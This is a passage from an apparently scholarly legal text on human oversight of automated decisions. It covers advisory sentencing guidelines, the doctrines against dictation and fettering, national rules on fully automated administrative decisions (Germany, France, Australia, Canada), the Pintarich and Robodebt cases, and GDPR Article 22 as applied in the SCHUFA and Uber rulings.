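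Some of the change has causes other than judges ignoring advice. Prosecutors often ask for a lower sentence when a defendant has helped them or has agreed to a quick guilty plea under an "early disposition" programme. These programmes spread after 2003, especially in immigration cases. Such cases grew from 18.9% of the federal caseload under the PROTECT Act to 29.0% in the period from late 2007. The U.S. Sentencing Commission also points to differences in how prosecutors charge cases and negotiate pleas. In 2003 the Commission changed how it recorded who had asked for a reduction, so the earlier figures in the last column are partly estimates.

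The national rate is also hard to compare from year to year because the mix of cases changes. It fell to 41.9% in 2022 and then rose by almost ten points in three years. In 2025 judges sentenced within the range in 69.8% of immigration cases but only 29.0% of drug trafficking cases. Without the immigration cases, the overall rate for 2025 would have been about 40%. The rate will therefore be higher in a year with more immigration prosecutions, even if no judge has changed approach.

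Still, prosecutors and caseloads probably don't account for all of it. Sentences where the judge went above the range, or below it without the prosecution's support, rose from 11.6% of the total in 2001 to 23.4% in 2025. The pattern by type of crime also suggests that judges use their freedom where they disagree with the guidelines. For possessing or distributing child pornography, the average guideline minimum rose from 36 months in the late 1990s to 115 months in 2007–2011, while the average sentence rose from 34 months to 93. By the later period, judges went below the range on their own initiative more often than they stayed within it.

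The advice nevertheless kept much of its force. For most offences the average sentence continued to rise and fall with the guideline minimum, although the gap below the average minimum grew from 10.2% in 2004 to 17.9% in 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) still calls the guidelines the starting point and anchor for every federal sentence. One reason may be the manual's wording. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* criticises the Commission for never rewriting the manual for an advisory system, so that it continued to read as if it dictated the result. The Commission simplified the procedure in November 2025, well after the period these figures cover.

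A sentence within the range doesn't prove that the judge followed the guidelines, since the judge might have chosen it anyway. The first guidelines were based heavily on the sentences judges had already been giving, so some agreement was to be expected. The same problem arises in studies of how judges use risk scores.

Advice also produces less uniform results than an order. In 2025 judges sentenced within the range in 76.4% of cases in the Western District of Texas and 11.8% in the Northern District of California. Different caseloads explain part of that gap, but the Commission's 2012 report found that sentences increasingly depended on which judge got the case, even within the same district.

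### Rules that stop advice from becoming an order

Advice can in effect become an order without any change in the law if officials stop considering whether to follow it. Common-law courts have developed three doctrines against this.

The rule against acting under dictation requires anyone to whom the law assigns a decision to make it themselves. The Supreme Court of India applied it in *Commissioner of Police v. Gordhandas Bhanji* (1951). The police commissioner of Bombay, who had the power to license cinemas, gave a man permission to build one after an advisory committee recommended it. Two months later he wrote to the man that the government had directed him to inform him that the permission was cancelled. The court upheld the permission because the commissioner was entitled to accept the committee's advice, even if he would have decided differently without it. But it held that the cancellation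 was invalid because the government had made that decision and had no power to do so.

An official can also give up a decision to someone who has not ordered anything. In *Lavender v. Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland in southern England. The housing minister refused, citing a policy of not releasing such land unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The English High Court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could give the agriculture minister's view great weight, but had in effect handed over the decision. The agriculture minister was entitled to object, but the policy turned his objection into a veto, which Parliament had not given the housing minister the power to create. A benefits office that refused every application a program had flagged would be open to the same criticism if the law had given the decision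 to its officials.

The rule against fettering discretion bars officials from applying a policy too rigidly. In *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology* (1970), a British ministry could give grants for industrial equipment but had decided not to fund any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords held that an authority with many applications to handle may adopt a policy, even one precise enough to call a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because the ministry had listened. An authority may therefore give the same answer nearly every time if it is willing to consider whether the case before it is different. A fixed cut-off in a scoring program could easily prevent that consideration if staff have no way to override it.

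Both doctrines apply only where the decision-maker has discretion. If a statute allows only one lawful decision, as with the flat 200-euro housing payment, there is no choice for a policy to restrict.

The last doctrine, from *Morgan v. United States* (1936), concerns what the decision-maker must know. The US Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum fees that livestock brokers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute entitled the brokers to a full hearing first. They alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments, and had relied on conversations with staff. The Supreme Court held that if this was true, his order setting the fees was invalid, because "the one who decides must hear."

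The court allowed somebody else to take the evidence and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, but it required the person who decides to consider and appraise it. That person may therefore use a clerk's summary, and presumably a program's, but may not sign a result without looking at the evidence behind it.

The case then went back to the lower court, where Secretary Henry Wallace testified about how he had reached the decision. He had read parts of the very long record to get the gist, read the brokers' written arguments and talked to his staff. In 1938 the Supreme Court accepted that this was enough, but it struck down the fees for another reason. The officials who had argued the government's case against the brokers had also advised the Secretary by drafting the findings he signed, and the brokers had never had a chance to see or answer those findings.

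The rule is hard to enforce. In 1941, at a later stage of the litigation, the Supreme Court said that nobody should have questioned Wallace about his reasoning, just as a litigant may not cross-examine a judge about a judgment. American courts now normally presume that officials considered what they were supposed to, and allow questions about their reasoning only on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Someone who suspects that an official merely signed a draft written by a subordinate or a program will therefore seldom get the chance to ask.

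## When a public authority may let a machine decide alone

In *Morgan*, the US Supreme Court held that the person who decides must consider the evidence. A fully automated benefits system has no such person. An applicant fills in a form, a program checks it against the rules, and the system sends a refusal before any official has seen the application. Many legal systems allow this for some decisions, but the authority usually needs a statute that permits it, and these statutes set very different limits.

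### Why an official's power does not pass to software

A statute normally gives a power to a particular person, such as a minister or a tax commissioner. Common-law courts presume that this person must exercise it personally unless the law allows them to delegate it. Since a 1943 English case, *Carltona*, courts have also let civil servants act in a minister's name, because no minister could handle every matter personally. In both situations, the power goes to a person who can be supervised and held to account. A program is neither an official nor a legal person, so it can't receive a power in either way.

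Officials must exercise some powers personally and cannot delegate them even to another person. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, about land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. The law required a minister to consider people's representations before deciding, but he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to apply his own mind to what they had written. Pasquale wants courts to use this doctrine against officials who let AI write their reasons, but he accepts automation where the stakes are low and the question simple, such as an online application for a fishing licence.

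In civil-law countries, by contrast, the power belongs to the office, or "organ", and not to the official who works there. Bello y Villarino (2023) suggests in *A Tale of Two Automated States* that this could make automation easier to fit in. German scholars still worried, because in traditional doctrine an official decision is a declaration of intent, and a computer has no intent. But German law already had binding acts that nobody intends in the particular case. Some permits count as granted if the authority misses its deadline, and lawyers classify a traffic signal as an official order to the drivers in front of it. In these cases, the legal effect comes from a general rule that somebody enacted beforehand.

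Authorities don't need a statute for every use of a computer. Sorting a ministry's letters, for example, decides nothing about anybody's rights.

### Germany: only where the authority has no choice

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, the general rule is that an authority may issue an administrative act (roughly, a binding decision on a particular matter) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. The section has been in force since 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* has the German text.

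Section 35a therefore permits nothing by itself. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* that it was deliberately written this way so that the legislature, not the administration, would choose which procedures to automate. For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern) lets the regional broadcasters issue fully automated notices for the fee that German households pay for public broadcasting, again only where the broadcasters have no discretion or margin of judgment. Vehicle registration also has its own clause.

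Before any question of discretion arises, an authority must decide whether the facts meet the legal conditions. It has a margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) where a condition is vague and courts largely accept the authority's view. Examiners marking a candidate's answer have such a margin, but most vague terms do not give one. For example, a court can decide for itself whether there is a "prevailing public interest". Read literally, section 35a would therefore let a legislature automate that decision, although it is at least as hard to program as many discretionary ones. Some scholars want to limit the section to simple decisions for this reason, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for that in its legislative history.

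The same test may exclude cases that a program could handle. For example, an office may formally have discretion even though only one outcome would be lawful on the facts. Some scholars think automation is permissible in such cases. They consider it a borderline case when internal guidelines fix how an office uses its discretion.

German tax law is more flexible and lets a tax office assess tax entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. An official handles it if a risk-management system flags the return, if a random check selects it, or if the taxpayer asks for an official in a special field on the form. Outside tax law, the authority must take account of relevant facts a person reports that the automated procedure would miss, such as a note from a housing-benefit applicant that she lost her job last week.

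That duty addresses a problem that Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021) describe in *Regulation and Policy*. Tax and social security suit automation because their rules often involve calculation and leave little discretion. But removing all discretion can defeat the purpose of a benefit when somebody is plainly in need and the rules don't cover their situation.

Bavaria's 2022 digital law has none of section 35a's restrictions. Authorities must instead check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and must offer advice and hearings by non-digital means.

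If an authority automates a decision without permission, the decision is usually unlawful but not void, so it binds the recipient until somebody successfully challenges it. A challenge may fail if the fault made no difference to the result. If the decision called for discretion, it may be void, because nobody exercised any.

Authorities have barely used full automation so far, partly because the law is restrictive. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that software that only supports an official's decision is far more common and faces few legal barriers. An office that cannot satisfy section 35a can therefore put an official at the end of the process, though it may matter under EU data protection law whether that official really decides anything.

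### France: only with rules the authority controls

In French law, whether an authority may let a machine decide alone doesn't depend on whether the authority has discretion. A 2018 data protection law allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect. They argued that authorities would give up their power to assess each person's situation, and objected in particular to self-learning algorithms.

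The Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the algorithm only applies rules and criteria that the authority sets in advance, and that those rules must comply with existing law. The Council also relied on the law's safeguards. The authority has to state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main features to the person affected if they ask. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Anyone affected can ask the authority to reconsider, and the second decision may not rest on the algorithm alone.

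The Council then concluded that an authority may not rely solely on a machine-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must understand and control its algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to their case.

This doesn't rule out every system that learns from data. If an authority trains a model on past housing-benefit cases, freezes it, and tests each new version before using it, the model no longer revises its own rules. The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle. An office can easily tell an applicant which income limit she exceeded, but it would struggle to explain a neural network with millions of parameters as clearly.

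### Australia: the computer's decision counts as the official's

Australian federal law uses a legal fiction to give automated decisions a human decision-maker. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, added in 2001, allows the Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Under what lawyers call a deeming clause, each of those decisions is treated as the Secretary's own. If a program refuses a pension, the applicant can appeal as if the Secretary had refused it.

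The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise automated decisions. Some do little more than grant the power, while newer ones tend to add safeguards. Most systems in use apply fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating a payment.

A deeming clause establishes who is responsible for a decision but doesn't determine which decisions suit a machine. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials preparing bills, says that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under legislation, and that the bill must name an office-holder with ultimate responsibility. For decisions that involve judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, officials should first take advice from the Attorney-General's Department.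 Parliamentary committees will check whether the program might fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria too rigidly. Unlike section 35a, the note doesn't prohibit automating discretion.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of Australian tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to remit, or cancel, all the interest, which the law allows in some circumstances. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer who could act in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

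The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sets out both men's accounts of their telephone call. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to show his bank. Celantano recorded in his note that Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest.

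Celantano then keyed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter bearing the Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it on 8 December without Celantano having read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Celantano could not explain in court how that sentence had got into the letter. The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The sum was only about A$17,000 more than the tax without interest.

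In February the office told his accountant that it was still considering the interest. It refused most of the request in May 2015 and demanded A$344,604.90. After two more requests, it agreed in May 2016 to cancel part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in the December letter and could not use it again.

He lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle both tax and interest. But they held that a decision to remit interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation", based on an earlier case about when a tribunal's decision becomes final. The letter could be the objective manifestation, but Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel more than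 A$75,000. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the majority's account of a decision was becoming out of date, because government departments already relied on software to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the office had acted within its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a mistake and signed it unread, the letter would still have been his decision. Kerr thought an authority should not be able to disown a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He also noted that the bank might have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

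Pintarich still owed the interest that the office had not cancelled, and had to pay the costs of the appeal. The court refused to let him argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office was estopped (barred from going back on a statement he had relied on), because he had raised both points too late. His attempt to take the case to the High Court, Australia's highest court, also failed, as Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports.

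The case makes deeming clauses more important, because if a decision needs a mental process, a program's output is not a decision unless a statute treats it as one. A person cannot safely rely on a favourable output from an unauthorised system, and the authority may be unable to enforce an unfavourable one. The majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue, which leaves later courts some room to depart from it. A deeming clause might not have helped Pintarich, since the template only produced letters and nobody had arranged for a program to decide about interest.

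Kerr's test is better for automated systems. The tax office chose the template and could have read the letter, and Pintarich had no control over either. In the office's favour, the three account statements it sent him before he paid still included the interest, which might have made him suspicious. But few people would trust a routine statement over a letter agreeing to a final figure.

### Robodebt and the reforms since

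Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the tax office's figure for the whole year. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference with evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have hidden income and to owe money back.

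Robodebt calculated debts from people's average income, but benefits depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show. Section 6A, a deeming clause, already allowed computers to make social security decisions. But an official who did the same calculation by hand would have had no legal basis for the debt either, and a power to automate only covers decisions that the official could lawfully have made.

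When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (2026) puts the number affected at half a million and the cost to taxpayers of addressing the injustice at about A$2 billion. In 2023, a royal commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with clear routes to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms. It also suggested a body to audit the systems.

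Australia still has no such framework. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025 and tasked the Attorney-General with developing it in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) cites findings that at least 23 agencies use automated decisions and only four disclose this explicitly on their websites. From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations under the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the personal information they use in significant automated decisions.

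In August 2026 parliament passed a bill extending automation to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) presents the new power as covering administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. But Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* quotes wording from the bill that also covers exercising a discretion and making an evaluative judgement. Before the bill passed, the government added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Publication will let people see that a program is deciding, but it gives them no right to have a person decide instead.

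### Canada: a scale of risk

Canada's federal government grades automated systems by how much harm they could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is an internal policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The directive sets rules for how departments use automation but doesn't give them the legal power to use it. In immigration cases, for example, that power comes from the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act.

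Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with a score for each answer. Some questions measure risk, for instance by asking whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, whether the effects are reversible, and whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain. Others measure mitigation, such as consultation, testing for bias, keeping an audit trail and offering an appeal.

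The department works out its risk score as a percentage of the maximum. If it has at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it then reduces the risk score by 15%. A score of up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

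A hypothetical program approves or refuses retraining grants for seasonal workers. It affects people with little money and uses personal data from other departments, but an appeal can reverse a refusal fairly quickly. Suppose its answers give it 56% of the risk points. The table shows how the result depends on the mitigation score.

| | Stronger safeguards | Slightly weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
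| Risk score | 56% | 56% |
| Mitigation score | 82% | 78% |
| Reduction | 56 × 0.15 = 8.4 | None |
| Final score | 56 − 8.4 = 47.6% | 56% |
| Level | II | III |
| Who may decide | The system alone | A person must make the final decision |

Four percentage points of mitigation therefore determine whether a person has to decide. The same is true of any system with a risk score between 51% and about 58%. Some of the safeguards, especially a quick appeal, reduce the harm from a wrong refusal, but others, such as consulting colleagues in other departments, do little for a worker who didn't get a grant. The department also answers the questions itself, so it has a reason to look for the extra points.

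The Canadian scale depends more on the consequences of a decision than the German rule does, and less on how much discretion the law leaves. A mechanical calculation that takes away somebody's income could therefore score higher than a trivial decision with plenty of discretion. Bello y Villarino objects that Canada and others concentrate on checking the system before it is used, when administrative law should also be concerned with whether the resulting decisions are fair. The directive's rules on explanations and appeals partly address this objection, but they usually depend on the affected person complaining.

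### The German payment order: a decision that an objection can stop

Section 35a does not cover the German order for payment from the rent case, because it governs administrative authorities and a court issues the order under the code of civil procedure. The machine needs no discretion because nobody checks at this stage whether the debt exists, and the order must state that nobody has checked.

Courts receive several million applications a year, and debtors object to roughly one order in ten. The low objection rate makes the procedure worthwhile, since judges would otherwise have to handle a huge number of undisputed claims. The rate is weaker evidence that the claims are justified, because although some debtors don't object because they owe the money, others don't open their post, don't understand the form or are afraid of a court case.

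The design is acceptable mainly because the process is easy to stop. The tenant in the rent case has two chances to object, and she can do so without giving reasons, hiring a lawyer or paying a fee. She doesn't have to prove that the heating was broken. If the dispute then goes to a judge, the landlord has to prove his claim.

Under Robodebt, people who stayed silent also faced consequences, but avoiding them took much more than a simple objection. Many had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt that the government had calculated by an unlawful method. The German creditor gets an enforceable order only if the debtor stays silent twice, a rule set in advance by statute.

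Even so, creditors have used the German procedure to avoid scrutiny. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on lenders who had obtained enforcement orders for loans with terms so unfair that the contracts were void. It held that a borrower could in some cases stop enforcement even after the deadlines had passed, if the lender had chosen the automated route knowing that a judge would have rejected the claim. The code now excludes consumer loans whose annual interest rate is more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate. The lender has to sue for these in the ordinary way, and a judge examines the claim even if the borrower never replies.

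## The right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

A German debtor can bring a judge into the automated payment procedure by objecting. EU data protection law gives broader protection, against companies as well as public authorities. It restricts decisions made by software alone and usually lets the person affected ask for a human to look at the case. The restriction still applies if there is an official at the end of the automated process who decides nothing.

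### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. The law barred courts from basing any ruling that involved assessing somebody's behaviour on an automated profile, and it barred administrative and private decisions of that kind from being based on such a profile alone. It also let people find out and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated processing when someone used the results against them.

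The word "alone" meant that a French official could still use a computer's profile of an applicant as advice, as long as something else also supported the decision.

When the European Commission drafted an EU directive in the early 1990s, it borrowed the French rule on administrative and private decisions. In its 1992 explanatory memorandum, the Commission warned that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. But the proposed rule covered only decisions based solely on the computer's result, not all those in which people defer to it. Courts and regulators still have to deal with this mismatch.

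Article 15 of the directive, adopted in 1995, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of, for instance, their work, creditworthiness or conduct. The article did little to restrain credit scoring. In 2014, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a score was not an automated decision if a person at the bank still had to make the final decision.

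The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the basic rule, adds explicit consent as an exception, restricts the use of sensitive data and spells out a right to human intervention.

### How Article 22 works

Suppose a woman applies online for housing benefit and a program refuses her within seconds. Article 22 covers the refusal if it counts as a decision, software alone made it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. If so, the refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies, and even then the office owes her certain safeguards.

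The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave the word a broad meaning in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A decision includes any act that changes a person's legal position or affects them about as seriously. This meaning is wider than the binding-effects test for acts of EU institutions. A refusal of housing benefit would meet both tests.

A solely automated decision needn't involve AI. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes a housing-benefit system in which a simple statistical model calculates the benefit from the applicant's income and the cost limits. Such a decision is solely automated if nobody reviews the result, even if an official posts the decision letter.

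The main reference on the effects is a set of guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2017 and revised in 2018. They list the denial of housing benefit as a legal effect. Refusing somebody a loan or a job usually doesn't take away anything they had a right to, but it can affect them just as much. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but the authorities thought some might reach it, such as when a company keeps showing advertisements for high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty.

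The benefits office therefore needs an exception. Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A public authority will normally need a law, because it has no contract with the applicant and her consent counts only if she gave it freely, which is doubtful when she needs the money for rent. The French law of 2018 and the German statutes that automate particular procedures provide this authorisation.

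That law must also contain suitable safeguards. According to the CJEU, these include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. Article 22 sets the same minimum for decisions based on a contract or consent. Software may use sensitive data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The debtor's right to object is probably an adequate safeguard for the German payment order.

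Article 22 can thus bring in a person at two stages. If somebody really considers the woman's application before the office refuses it, the decision isn't solely automated and the article doesn't apply. If nobody does, she can ask for a person to consider it afterwards. But she has to know she can ask, and she goes without the benefit while she waits.

The CJEU held that Article 22, though worded as a "right", is a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it. An office that automates refusals when none of the article's exceptions applies breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

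### Police and prosecutors

A separate law, Directive 2016/680, governs the data that police, prosecutors and similar authorities use to prevent, investigate or punish crime. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Only a law can authorise an exception, and it must provide at least for human intervention. The directive has no exceptions for contract or consent, because a suspect has no contract with the police and could hardly consent freely. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

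Air passenger screening shows why human review matters. Under EU law, states automatically compare passengers' booking details with databases and risk criteria, and an official must review each match individually before anyone acts on it. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in 2022, the CJEU noted that at least five in six people the systems flagged in 2018 and 2019 proved on review to be false matches. It held that states must give reviewers clear and precise criteria. It also barred self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger.

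### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a score, which is the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. To do this, it assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it had used or how much weight each carried, citing trade secrecy. It said it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions about contracts.

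Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. SCHUFA's position was that it advised the bank and the bank made the decision. The Federal Court of Justice had accepted essentially the same position in 2014.

The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The processing was solely automated, since SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces the score, if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

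The Court wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it had reached the score, and the bank would be unable to explain it because banks generally don't have that information. The score would be a preparatory act, like the opening of an anti-dumping investigation. But an importer can challenge the preparatory steps once the final duty is imposed, whereas OQ might never have learned why her score was poor.

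The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal, but SCHUFA must now qualify for one of the exceptions. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court for it to determine whether German law provides one. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how businesses use a score but not how an agency produces it.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

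No law obliged the banks to follow SCHUFA's scores, so legally the scores were only advice. The CJEU looked at how the banks used them. *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (National Law Review, 2023) explains that it is enough for a score to rule the person out in practice, even if it does not automatically lead to a legal decision.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that Article 22 can now also cover a company that only produces scores for others. Suppose the housing-benefit office buys fraud scores from a contractor, and its officials reject almost everyone with a high score. Even if the officials sign every letter, calculating the scores may count as automated decision-making, which would need a law to authorise it. If the contractor works purely on the office's instructions, the office is probably responsible.

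Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA to a public authority two weeks after the judgment. The Austrian employment service wanted to use a program that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorts them into three groups, and the grouping influences the support they receive. A lower court had held that Article 22 didn't apply because the service's advisers had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and held that the lower court first had to establish how far the program's result would determine what the advisers did.

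It is unclear how strongly a bank must draw on a score before the score becomes a decision. The phrase "draws strongly" comes from the Wiesbaden court's question and does not appear in the GDPR. The CJEU also referred to a score that plays a "determining role" and to refusals in almost all cases, but did not say whether refusals in, for instance, 70% of cases would be enough. Verfassungsblog (2023) objects that it is not clear that a score is a decision at all, and that the CJEU relied on the lower court's description of how third parties use the score.

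The test is particularly hard for a credit agency to apply. Whether its score counts as a decision or as advice could depend on whether a bank relies on it or weighs it against the applicant's salary and savings, and the agency doesn't see the bank's files. Even if low scores usually lead to refusals, that doesn't prove the bank relied on the score, and the American sentencing guidelines raised the same problem. A loan officer who studies every application properly might still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because many of them have debts they can't repay.

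The CJEU could have made the test clearer by asking whether loan officers had the time, information and authority to go against the score. But a test based only on who makes the final decision would be worse, since any company could satisfy it by employing someone to click "approve".

### What people can find out about a decision

When Article 22 applies, the person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. An Austrian court held that the agency owed her an explanation, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already told her enough, so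 she went back to court.

The CJEU held that the agency must give the phone customer a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't understand the result from either. The Court suggested that an agency might tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the phone customer might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for another year.

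An explanation like that helps someone correct a mistake. It is less useful to someone who objects to the criteria, because it doesn't show whether a recent move is good evidence that a person won't pay a phone bill.

A company can't automatically refuse a request for an explanation by claiming trade secrecy. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't stipulate in advance that trade secrecy always takes priority.

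Freddi Ramel, a Swedish journalist, obtained the code that the town of Trelleborg uses to automate decisions on social assistance. Biber reports that neither the officials nor the company that built the system had explained satisfactorily how it worked. The town argued that the code was a trade secret, but an administrative court of appeal ruled that it was a public document. Access to the code lets experts examine the whole system, though most applicants would probably get more from a few plain sentences about their own case. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems.

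### What counts as meaningful human involvement

In SCHUFA, the agency and the lender were separate companies. More often, the software and the person who reviews its output belong to the same organisation, and the dispute is about whether the review is real. Under the European guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

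The UK's Information Commissioner expects reviewers to weigh the program's recommendation and consider factors the program left out. In guidance put out for consultation in 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect the result even when a person formally makes the decision.

Reviewers also need some idea of why the program reached its result. In 2020 the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. The court drew on an official opinion, which Biber quotes, that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why it has found a link. According to the opinion, an authority that bases its actions even partly on such a system cannot properly justify them. This seems too sweeping. If a program flags an application because two addresses don't match, a caseworker can check the addresses, however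 the program learned to look for them. But a caseworker who is given only a risk score has almost nothing to check.

The best-known rulings on human review come from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided three cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023. According to Biber, the processes that the court treated as automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and deactivating the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. Ride assignments help determine what a driver earns over weeks, even if a single one may seem trivial.

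Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that people had made these decisions because a specialist team in Kraków reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber hadn't shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications, and nobody had talked to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions.

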